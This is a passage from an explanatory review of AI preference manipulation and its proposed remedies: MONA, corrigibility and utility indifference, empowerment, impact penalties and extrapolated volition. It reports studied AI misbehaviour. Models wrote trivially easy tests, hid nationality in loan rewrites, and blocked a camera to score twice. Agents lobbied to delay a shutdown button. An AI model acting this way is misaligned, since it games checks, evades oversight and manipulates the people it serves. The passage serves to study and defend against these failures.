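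They therefore replace the rating with p_t · p_0, a reward that measures how close a person's present preferences are to their initial ones. Repeatedly showing the item closest to the person's taste doesn't keep their preferences in place unless the item is a perfect match, because small pulls in one direction add up. They instead choose at random among several items whose pulls cancel out.

Suppose that Alice's taste in music lies exactly between two kinds of song, each 30 degrees away, and let η be 0.1. If a feed plays only one kind, then after ten songs her taste is about 13 degrees from that kind, and her rating has risen from 0.87 to 0.98. If the feed instead chooses between the two kinds at random, with equal odds, before each song, the pulls tend to cancel and her taste stays roughly where it was. Her ratings then also stay near 0.87, so the feed gives up the higher ratings it could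 have gotten by changing her taste.

Dean and Morgenstern prove that under a suitable random mix, the total departure from p_0 grows only with the logarithm of time, whereas under a single imperfect item it grows in proportion to time. The proof assumes that people become less sensitive over time, that the catalogue is varied enough to surround the person's taste, and that the platform knows the person's initial taste. They show that ratings without noise can reveal the initial taste if the recommended items are varied enough, but leave the noisy case to future work. The analysis is theoretical and uses no data from real users.

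The model also assumes that only recommendations change people's preferences. This makes stationary preferences identical to the no-action baseline, but the two differ for real people. If a friend introduced Alice to a different kind of music, the same random mix would tend to pull her back to her old taste. This is reward lock-in, and a system with this objective would have an incentive to influence her whenever her taste started to change.

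### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The remedies so far all need a model of the user's preferences. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes a method meant to work without one. The name is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce a long plan that nobody understands. MONA gives credit for two things only. It chooses the action a in situation s that maximises

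r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a),

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A system trained this way can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. An assistant would gain nothing by making Alice dependent on it this month to get better ratings from her next month.

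They tested MONA in three settings, none of which involved changing a person. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, on tasks with two steps:

- In a coding task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests, which poor programs could pass. With MONA it earned less of the reward that training measured, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.
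- In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The data made nationality useful for the decision. Ordinary training taught the model to hide it in the tone, so that an English applicant's finances sounded worse than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA its decisions didn't depend on nationality.
- In a small grid world, an agent could block a camera in order to score twice. Agents that planned far ahead did this, and MONA agents did not.

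#### Who gives the approval

The loan task also showed how MONA can fail. In one version, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a frozen copy of the model making the loan decision. When they used that copy's success as the approval, the hidden signals returned. A company that used last month's engagement figures as its "approval" could expect the same problem, because those figures would already include the effects of changing its users.

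Approval from a person is safer but can still go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a plan sound better than it is. The overseer's aims also matter. An editor who foresaw that provocative items would give people a profitable taste for them, and approved of that, would train the feed to provoke people.

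MONA also doesn't stop bad behaviour that earns its reward in a single step, and the researchers give sycophancy as an example. They advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That may be difficult with persuasion, since even a single message can change people's views. MONA also limits performance, because a system can't learn a brilliant plan that its overseer fails to appreciate. In early 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

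In practice, the overseer would often be another trained model. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the grid world. In the original results, agents cheated in 91.5 percent of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect overseer, they never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of runs. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps rather than about a million, so it had probably not learned enough to complete the task or to cheat at it. The result therefore leaves open whether a learned overseer is safe.

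### Asking what people want to want

Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that remedies based only on what causes a preference to change can't work, because two people may undergo the same change for the same reason and only one of them may want it. For example, someone who dislikes mushrooms may wish that they liked them. A feed that keeps their tastes stationary will never help them change, and one with a path-specific objective will help only by accident.

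They propose learning people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences, such as the wish to like mushrooms. Alice likes burgers but wishes she didn't, while another person might eat them with no regrets. Their orders would look identical, but a recommender that respected meta-preferences would treat them differently. People also care how their preferences change, which Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. Alice might be glad to lose interest in burgers by learning to cook, but not because an app had shamed her.

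Ashton and Franklin suggest that before showing something likely to change a user, a recommender should describe the change and request consent, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show users the preferences it has inferred. Someone who has watched several musicals from the 1970s could then confirm a new interest or explain that it was a passing one.

To ask such questions, the recommender would need to forecast how each recommendation changes people, as Carroll and colleagues tried to do. Users would also have to put up with the questions, and most might agree to everything without reading it, as many people do with cookie notices.

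Meta-preferences can change too. Ashton and Franklin argue that they are more stable than ordinary preferences, since walking past a fast-food restaurant may make someone want a burger but won't stop them wanting to be healthy. But they admit that a recommender could change the meta-preference first and then change the preference with the user's full consent. An assistant might persuade Alice that worrying about food is neurotic, after which she would gladly accept the burgers it offered. Ashton and Franklin don't know how easy this would be. Adding preferences about meta-preferences only moves the problem up a level, because a system that earned more when people consented would have a reason to change those too.

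### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Information required | Influence it is meant to stop | Good influence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on shifts | A model of how users choose and change, and a baseline | Shifts towards items that users would not otherwise have liked | Welcome changes that the baseline doesn't include |
| Path-specific objective | A causal graph, a baseline and estimates of users' preferences | Changing preferences as a means to reward, but not as a side effect | Deliberately helping someone acquire a taste |
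| Stationary preferences | Users' initial preferences and a varied catalogue | Lasting change of any kind | All growth, including growth that began elsewhere |
| MONA | An overseer who can judge each step in advance | Plans over several steps that the overseer would not approve | Good plans that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Consent based on meta-preferences | Forecasts of each change, and what users think of it | Changes that users don't want | Changes that users would welcome only afterwards |

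Nobody has compared these remedies in the same experiment. In theory, the path-specific objective requires the least moral judgement from designers, because they only need to say which parts of a person are off limits, not what those parts should be like. However, it does not address side effects. Requiring stationary preferences is the other extreme. It addresses even accidental drift, but it assumes that preferences should stay the same, which almost nobody would accept for a whole life.

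Requiring consent comes closest to respecting the person, but it would rule out the nudges from her trainer that Diana refuses when she is tired and is grateful for later. MONA is the only one of these approaches that doesn't require a baseline, but it leaves the decision to an overseer, who would still need some view of which changes are acceptable.

### Tests on language models

Few tests from 2025 and 2026 apply these remedies to language models that could change a user's preferences. The two language-model tasks in MONA are about cheating in coding and loan decisions. Other recent work deals mostly with flaws in the reward model.

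*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines reward models that favour answers for being flattering, padded or vague. Such features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The proposed remedy is further training on contrasting pairs of answers, which penalises the reward model for preferring the one with the unwanted feature. This makes sense when the reward model scores flattery higher than people do. It can't solve the problem Cheng and colleagues found, where people themselves gave higher ratings to replies that flattered them.

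*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) studies a setting closer to that of a chatbot that talks with someone over time. It trains a model in multi-turn conversations with simulated users and penalizes tricks that raise the reward model's score, such as asking several questions at once. With the penalties, performance on a separate evaluation, MindEval, stayed high. Without them, it improved at first and then fell, even as the reward model's score kept rising. But the penalties apply to what the model writes, not to its effect on the user, so a chatbot could avoid every penalized trick and still change what people want.

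Applying a shift penalty to a chatbot would require forecasting how each possible reply might change a person, and a reply can affect beliefs, moods and preferences at once. It would also require a default reply for comparison, and a random sentence isn't a sensible baseline for a conversation.

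## Corrigibility, empowerment and other proposals that presuppose a person's goals

Some researchers hope to avoid deciding which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve by building a system that people can always correct, or one that makes people better able to get whatever they want. Either kind could help Alice without a theory of what is good for her. But if the system can change what Alice wants, it could leave her free to correct it while making sure she never wants to.

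### Two ways to defeat a shutdown button

Suppose developers can press a button to shut down an AI system, but the system can reach its goal only if it keeps running. It could disable the button or talk the developers out of pressing it. Byrnes points out that either would go against what people normally mean by corrigibility. In a simulation of a toy factory with a stop button, an agent with any ability to lobby the people in charge used that ability to delay the button press.

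*Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, requires a correctable system to tolerate attempts to change it or shut it down. The system also "must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers", even though most goals would give it an incentive to do so. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the rule against manipulation in objecting to a later list of requirements that omitted it. Some researchers also leave it out, using "corrigibility" to mean only that a system doesn't resist shutdown or changes to its goals.

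Suppose, with made-up numbers, that finishing a task earns a system 10 points, shutting down earns 0, and the developers will press the button with probability 0.5. Talking them out of it raises the expected total from 5 to 10. Soares and colleagues examined a remedy called utility indifference, which pays the system a bonus when it shuts down:

E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press].

Here U_N is the score for normal operation and U_S is the score for shutting down. The bonus in this case is 10 points, so the system's expected total is the same whatever the developers decide, and it gains nothing by influencing them. It also gains nothing by keeping the button working, so it has no incentive to repair a broken one.

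*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a similar idea to systems that developers continue to update. The system predicts the reward it would get if it could prevent an update without losing any reward by doing so, and that prediction determines its reward when it accepts the update. Agents learned such goals in two small grid worlds and behaved as intended. But the method is meant to preserve performance on the original goal, so a feed rewarded for clicks would presumably still gain by changing its users' tastes, even though it would gain nothing by stopping its developers from retraining it.

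A system that is still learning its goal from people has a further reason to influence them. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that the system must have some values while it learns, because without any it would have no motivation to do anything, including learn. Those provisional values may lead it to avoid some questions and slant others.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a system five separate objectives: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Their weights are so far apart that no gain on a less important objective can make up for a loss on a more important one. Nayebi proves that such a system is corrigible in a version of the off-switch game, in which a person decides whether to switch off a machine and neither has all the relevant information.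 The truthfulness objective should stop a system from lying to avoid being shut down. It is less clear whether it would stop a system from avoiding shutdown with honest arguments, like those that swayed the analysts who used Claude Code.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms's *CAST* (2024), short for "Corrigibility as Singular Target", proposes making corrigibility a system's only goal, because any other goal could give it a reason to resist correction. According to *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of the proposal, such a system would keep records of its reasoning, alert the user to problems and shut down when told to. It would also keep to a local scope. For example, it shouldn't assume that a user wants it to do something about malaria abroad just because the user would prefer that people there didn't die of it.

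Harms then tried to express the idea mathematically in *Formal (Faux) Corrigibility* (2024), which the summary condenses to empowerment times low impact. A person has power, in this sense, if what happens depends on what they value. The measure compares two averages:

power = E[v(d) | the person acts on v] − E[v(d) | the person acts on v′].

Here d is the outcome, v(d) is how good it is according to values v, and v and v′ are drawn independently from a fixed range of values that people might have. Suppose Alice is equally likely to want soup or a burger, and that getting what she wants is worth 1 point. If she gets whatever she orders, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.5, so her power is 0.5. If the assistant makes her order pizza regardless of what she wants, the two averages are equal and her power is 0.

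This penalises an assistant that dictates Alice's order, but not one that gives her a taste for pizza. The formula asks how well her orders would serve each taste she might have, so it doesn't register a change in the taste she does have. Harms therefore adds a separate measure of how far the system has changed someone's values:

D(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

P(V | π) is the probability distribution over the person's values under the system's policy π. P(V | π₀) is the distribution if the system does nothing, which is the earlier no-action baseline applied to values. D is some measure of the difference between the two distributions.

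Harms calls this a bad choice because it discourages a system from talking about the history of philosophy if that would change someone's values, even in ways they would welcome, but he doesn't know how to improve on it. It also stops the system from protecting people from other people's influence. If an advertiser would have given Alice a craving for burgers while the assistant stood idle, the penalty favours letting the craving develop. Harms concedes that in the extreme case the system might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them.

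Byrnes thought Harms had understated the problem, since plain facts can change what someone wants. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to changes in terminal values, meaning what a person wants for its own sake. An assistant could change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it was closed, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection. But applying the penalty this way requires a system to separate a real person's values from their plans, and Carroll and colleagues noted that existing methods for learning rewards can't do this reliably.

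Harms also distinguishes corrigibility from serving a person's preferences. Suppose that on Monday he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but doesn't trust an AI system to rearrange his brain. A system that served his preferences might make the change anyway, but Harms thinks a corrigible one should follow his instructions and leave his future wishes alone, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

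Without a good formula, Harms suggests training on examples. Developers would start with familiar tasks where people agree on what counts as manipulation, train the system to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relax that restriction. *CAST* acknowledges that a nearly corrigible system might become less corrigible over time rather than more, and that the wrong people could easily misuse a fully corrigible one. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, almost no empirical work had followed, so nobody had tested whether examples can teach the distinction that the formula lacks.

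### Giving people more options

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) proposes that AI systems should increase people's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Cannell argues that curiosity, fun and many other human drives come from empowerment, because being able to do more is useful for almost any goal. A system could therefore help people without knowing their goals, and it would have a strong reason to keep them alive, since death would end their ability to affect outcomes. He makes exceptions for drives such as sexual attraction and love. One critic replied that these remaining desires are the ones that determine which future people would choose.

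The standard definition comes from information theory. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about what happens later,

max I(A; S),

where A is the person's actions, S is the later state of the world, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action reliably produces its own outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Suppose that Alice can have any of four dinners, which gives her log₂ 4 = 2 bits. An assistant that finds her four more raises this to 3 bits. An assistant that makes her crave burgers every night leaves it at 2 bits, because she could still order the others.

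An assistant might increase Alice's empowerment by manipulating her, for example by frightening her into saving money. Cannell accepts this. He wrote in reply to Byrnes that empowerment is not the absence of manipulation, and that manipulating people could sometimes be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He compares the problem to raising children and thinks every approach to alignment will face it. That may be true, but if manipulating people can empower them, empowerment can't replace an account of manipulation.

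Byrnes understood Cannell to hope that an AI system would learn what it means for its own goals to be safe from interference, then apply that idea to people. He doubts that the idea would transfer. A system that wants paperclips will protect that goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. People often don't know what they want in the long run, and when they object to manipulation, they object partly to how someone interferes while they find out. Cannell replied that he expects powerful systems to seek their own empowerment, but that this drive alone would make them dangerous.

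### Agency as predictable ends and unpredictable means

Someone watching a chess grandmaster play a beginner can predict who will win but not the next move. *Vingean agency* (2022), by Abram Demski, builds on earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and uses this pattern to define an agent, relative to an observer, as something whose results the observer can predict better than the steps that lead to them. A system that could recognise agency this way might also learn to preserve it.

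Byrnes objects that brainwashing would leave this kind of agency intact. If a system made someone want paperclips above all else, and that person devised an ingenious plan to make them, an observer could still predict that the person would make paperclips but not how. The definition concerns how people pursue their goals, but manipulation can happen earlier, when the goals form.

One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay tried to extend the idea to changes of mind, using the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle:

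P_now(X | P_later(X) = p) = p.

In words, if I learned that I would later give X a probability of p, I should give it that probability now. This makes sense when I expect to learn something in between, but not when I expect to be drunk. If Alice knew that reading her test results would convince her to avoid salt, she could reasonably start avoiding it today, but knowing that a week of shaming would convince her that her friends despise her would give her no reason to believe it today. The participant calls changes that respect the principle legitimate and the others illegitimate, but admits that this only names the distinction, since Alice must already know which processes she trusts.

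The participant also suggests that developers apply the idea by training a fast AI system to predict where a slow, trusted process of human deliberation would lead. Byrnes agrees that "legitimate" is probably a better word than "not manipulative", but thinks it covers a complicated mixture of desires about how people learn from AI systems.

### A system with no stake in the conclusion

*The Ground of Optimization* (2020), by Alex Flint, describes optimisation as a tendency to end up in a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances along the way. For example, a house with a thermostat returns to the same temperature after someone opens a window.

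This suggests a test for steering. If Alice ends up wanting soup whatever objections she starts with, because her assistant adapts its arguments to each one, the assistant is optimising for soup. If it only gave her relevant information, her conclusion would depend more on her initial views. A system that didn't steer in this sense could still change people's desires, but not towards anything in particular. The path-specific objective has a similar aim.

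Byrnes thinks this comes close to what people mean by fair influence, but he rejects it as a general solution. He wants advanced AI systems to discover important and surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them. A good explainer notices where the listener is confused and tries another approach until they understand. By Flint's definition, the explainer is optimising the listener's state of mind. Beliefs and desires also depend on each other, so a system that tries to change people's beliefs will be influencing their desires as well. Byrnes concludes that a system unconcerned with what people end up believing would explain things badly.

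One reply is that the system could aim for people to fully understand the evidence without aiming for any particular conclusion. After a good explanation, Alice should be able to say what her blood test means and why a doctor might worry, and she could still order the burger. This seems to answer much of Byrnes's objection, because a teacher can check whether someone understands an argument separately from whether they accept it. But the system would still have to choose which arguments to explain, and that choice can be enough to steer someone.

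Sincerity doesn't solve the problem either. As another participant observed, a conspiracy theorist may work just as hard to clear up what he sees as your confusion. A third suggested that AI systems should influence beliefs only on the questions people ask them, without considering what those beliefs will lead people to do. If a system predicted bad consequences, it could explain them openly in a note. This would make the system less helpful, but people could more easily see what it was trying to change.

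### Limiting a system's impact

Changing someone's goals can have large effects later, so a penalty on large effects might discourage an AI from doing so. Byrnes replies that such a penalty can't distinguish counsel from manipulation, because both can change a person's goals. The assistant that explained Alice's test results and the one that shamed her would have about the same impact.

Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, measures impact by what a system becomes able to do. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for taking action a in state s:

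R(s, a) − λ Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|.

Q_i is how well the system could later achieve some other goal i, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action that makes the system much better or worse at achieving many other goals therefore incurs a large penalty.

The penalty would catch some kinds of manipulation, but it protects people's power over a system better than it protects their tastes. If an assistant turned Alice into a yes-man, it could use her to achieve almost anything, so nearly every Q_i would rise. A system that talked developers out of pressing a shutdown button would also be able to do much more than if it had kept quiet. But only changing Alice's favourite dinner from soup to burgers might have little effect on what an assistant could achieve elsewhere.

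Byrnes makes the more basic objection that the method assumes agents freely choose what to do, when their decisions have earlier causes that a system can influence. Nayebi uses a version of attainable utility preservation for one of five objectives, low impact, and handles truthfulness separately.

### What people would want after reflection

Another possible baseline for judging influence is what someone would conclude after thinking for as long as they needed under good conditions. Influence towards that conclusion would count as counsel, and influence away from it as manipulation. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished they were. Under this proposal, the AI should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree.

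This baseline avoids a problem with Harms's penalty. Under it, a philosophy lesson that Alice would value on reflection counts as help, and so does protecting her from an advertiser. But the baseline may not give a definite answer. In an essay on idealised values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that there are many ways to idealise a person, that they can lead to different values, and that perhaps nothing makes one of them the correct one. Alice might come to value tradition if she reflected first with her family, and independence if she reflected first alone. She would then have to use her current values to choose how to reflect.

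Byrnes adds that a person with infinite time to think might go mad, and that some people might never arrive at true beliefs. A system that served Alice's idealised wishes might also refuse her present instructions, so it wouldn't be corrigible now. A participant in the discussion, replying to the user habryka, agreed that extrapolated volition would distinguish help from manipulation if it existed, but doubted that it does, because people have contradictory desires.

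Another contribution, based on a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, describes how a system could avoid relying on a single idealised self. The system considers the future self that would result from each action it could take, and takes an action only if those future selves, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve of showing it, but all the others could ask an honest AI what that world would be like, and nearly all would hate it. The system therefore wouldn't show the advertisement.

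This proposal resembles ParetoUD, except that a single future self can't veto an action. The result depends heavily on how much weight each future self gets. Suppose that one experience would raise a person's concern for cats by 1 unit, and nothing would lower it. If the system gives equal weight to the selves who have that experience and those who don't, the person's concern for cats rises by about half a unit. The participant who described the proposal wasn't confident they had understood it, and expected it to give garbage outcomes for extremely intelligent systems if people relied only on future humans to judge.

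### Byrnes's argument against the concept

Byrnes considered most of these approaches while looking for what the researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition so precise that a powerful system could optimise for it without exploiting a gap. He suspects that manipulation, corrigibility and empowerment all lack one.

1. People experience wants as having no earlier cause. If I decide to drink my coffee, the decision seems to begin with me. When people learn of a cause, such as a hormone that makes them hungry, the want seems less their own.
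2. People use this intuition to identify manipulation. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and the person presses it, the press seems to come from Bob's will. People also judge by whether an influence seems good or bad, so they tend to call it counsel when they like it and manipulation when they don't.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system would learn that every human decision has earlier causes. The better it could predict how people respond, the less use it would have for the idea of a will that starts from nothing. Alice's desires would look like any other part of the world that responds to intervention.
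4. If the system's goal of avoiding manipulation depended on that idea, the goal might no longer constrain its plans. It could gradually change what people want, or what society approves of, and classify everything it did as helpful advice.

Byrnes considers a possible objection to the argument, that people know their decisions have causes and still manage to help each other. He compares the intuition about free will to the way the moon seems to follow someone walking at night. A NASA engineer can see the moon this way and still calculate its orbit correctly, because the calculation uses a different model. But if an AI system planned its conversations with an accurate model of people, and its idea of manipulation belonged to an inaccurate one, that idea might not affect its plans. Byrnes also notes that people who become skilled at influencing others usually regard their influence as inspiration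 or leadership.

The third step is the weakest. Knowing what causes something doesn't usually make the concept useless. A doctor who knows what causes an illness can still distinguish sickness from health, and a system that understood every influence on Alice could still record which ones she was aware of, which involved falsehoods and which she had agreed to. The first two steps describe how people often think about manipulation, but they don't rule out defining it by these other features. The previous accounts of manipulation show that such a definition is hard to find, but mostly because of counterexamples, such as nagging, and not because of free will.

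### Replies from the discussion

#### Goals inside one mind

Wentworth thinks a good definition probably exists. He argues that general intelligence divides problems into smaller ones and gives each to a part of the mind. A part working on one subgoal could often do better by taking over another part. If parts did this all the time, the mind couldn't solve complicated problems, so any general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other.

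Byrnes answered with the example of someone who has to dry a wool sweater before going out. The dryer's hottest setting would be fastest but would shrink the sweater. The person doesn't forget about looking nice while drying it, because that larger goal stays in the background and rules out bad plans. On this view, people have no separate parts that need protection from each other. One reply was that people do get caught up in subgoals and lose sight of the reason for them. Another participant pointed out that someone who needs to buy food never seriously considers vomiting to make their future self hungrier, and that this restraint needs an explanation even if the mind has no separate parts.

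Wentworth admits that his argument doesn't describe the mechanism. Even if researchers found it, they might not learn from it how a system should treat Alice. The parts of one mind serve a common goal, so an observer can tell when one of them has gone wrong. Alice and her assistant don't share a goal in that way, and her goal may be partly undetermined.

#### Human judgement

Several participants thought that people could tell manipulation from help well enough without a definition. Someone who consents to therapy or coaching is accepting influence, and most people would call that help. A user could also instruct an AI system to avoid anything the user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. Others replied that some people consent to therapy or coaching and later feel manipulated, so prior consent doesn't settle every case.

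A longer dispute concerned a system that follows such instructions but also slightly prefers pink ponies. One side argued that the result is acceptable if the system honestly reports how it is presenting the options and the user still ends up wanting ponies. The other side expected the system to search through everything it could say for the messages that promote ponies most without the user objecting. A user who looked at the whole process from outside might call it manipulation, even though no single message seemed wrong at the time.

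Byrnes regards relying on human judgement as giving up on a definition, and he worries that people's judgement can drift. If a system avoids only what people currently disapprove of, it can, in small steps, change what they disapprove of. He thinks the system might recognise this pattern as bad and stop, but he doesn't know how to be confident that it would.

#### Concepts without free will

Other participants tried to describe manipulation without referring to free will. One said that A deceives H when A tells H something false or partial, H forms a wrong belief, and H then acts on it in a way that serves A's preferences over H's own. This is close to Ward and colleagues' causal definition. Another argued that wanting can be understood as control, as when a system keeps reducing the difference between the state of the world and a target, and that concepts such as corrigibility remain useful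 once people rebuild them on this basis.

Byrnes accepts that a precise concept can overlap with a confused one, but he replies that the precise versions proposed so far don't cover what he needs. The account of deception works well when H has definite preferences and A gives H a false belief, but it helps less when A changes H's preferences with a series of true statements.

A different reply defines influence as counsel if it benefits the person and as manipulation if it harms them and benefits the influencer, with benefit measured by evolutionary fitness. This definition gives a definite answer, but few people would accept fitness as a standard for their own lives, because an assistant that persuaded Alice to have six children she didn't want could count as giving her counsel.

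### Brain-like systems and language models

Byrnes studies possible future AI systems that learn and form motives somewhat as human brains do, and he declines to say how his conclusions apply to language models. Several of those conclusions don't depend on how an AI is designed. True information can change anyone's goals, a limit on an AI's impact can't separate advice from manipulation, and a good explainer must adapt to the listener. People's present approval is also a weak safeguard if the system relying on it can change what they approve of.

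Other conclusions depend more on the design. Byrnes says his most promising ideas for giving a brain-like system motives work only for a limited number of simple or concrete goals, such as those directly related to people's feelings. He therefore rejects extrapolated volition and Harms's distinction between values and plans as practical solutions, even where he finds them reasonable. He also expects his systems to need strong desires about how the world turns out, and fears that these would eventually override softer motives such as respect for norms.

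Language models learn from human writing, including a lot about manipulation, so developers can train them on examples of it without first defining it. Because a model predicts what people write, it may also keep using the ordinary concept, including the intuitions about free will that come with it. But a model that earns reward for influencing people may still manipulate them, even if it can use the word correctly. The trained chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulations usually justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good, much as Byrnes would predict. The more developers train language models to achieve results over long tasks, the more his worry about strong desires is likely to apply to them too.

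Byrnes specifies that people should judge an influence before it happens, since a brainwashed person would be glad of the brainwashing afterwards. Developers could follow this advice by asking people whom a system hasn't yet influenced, but they will find fewer such people as more people start talking with AI systems daily.
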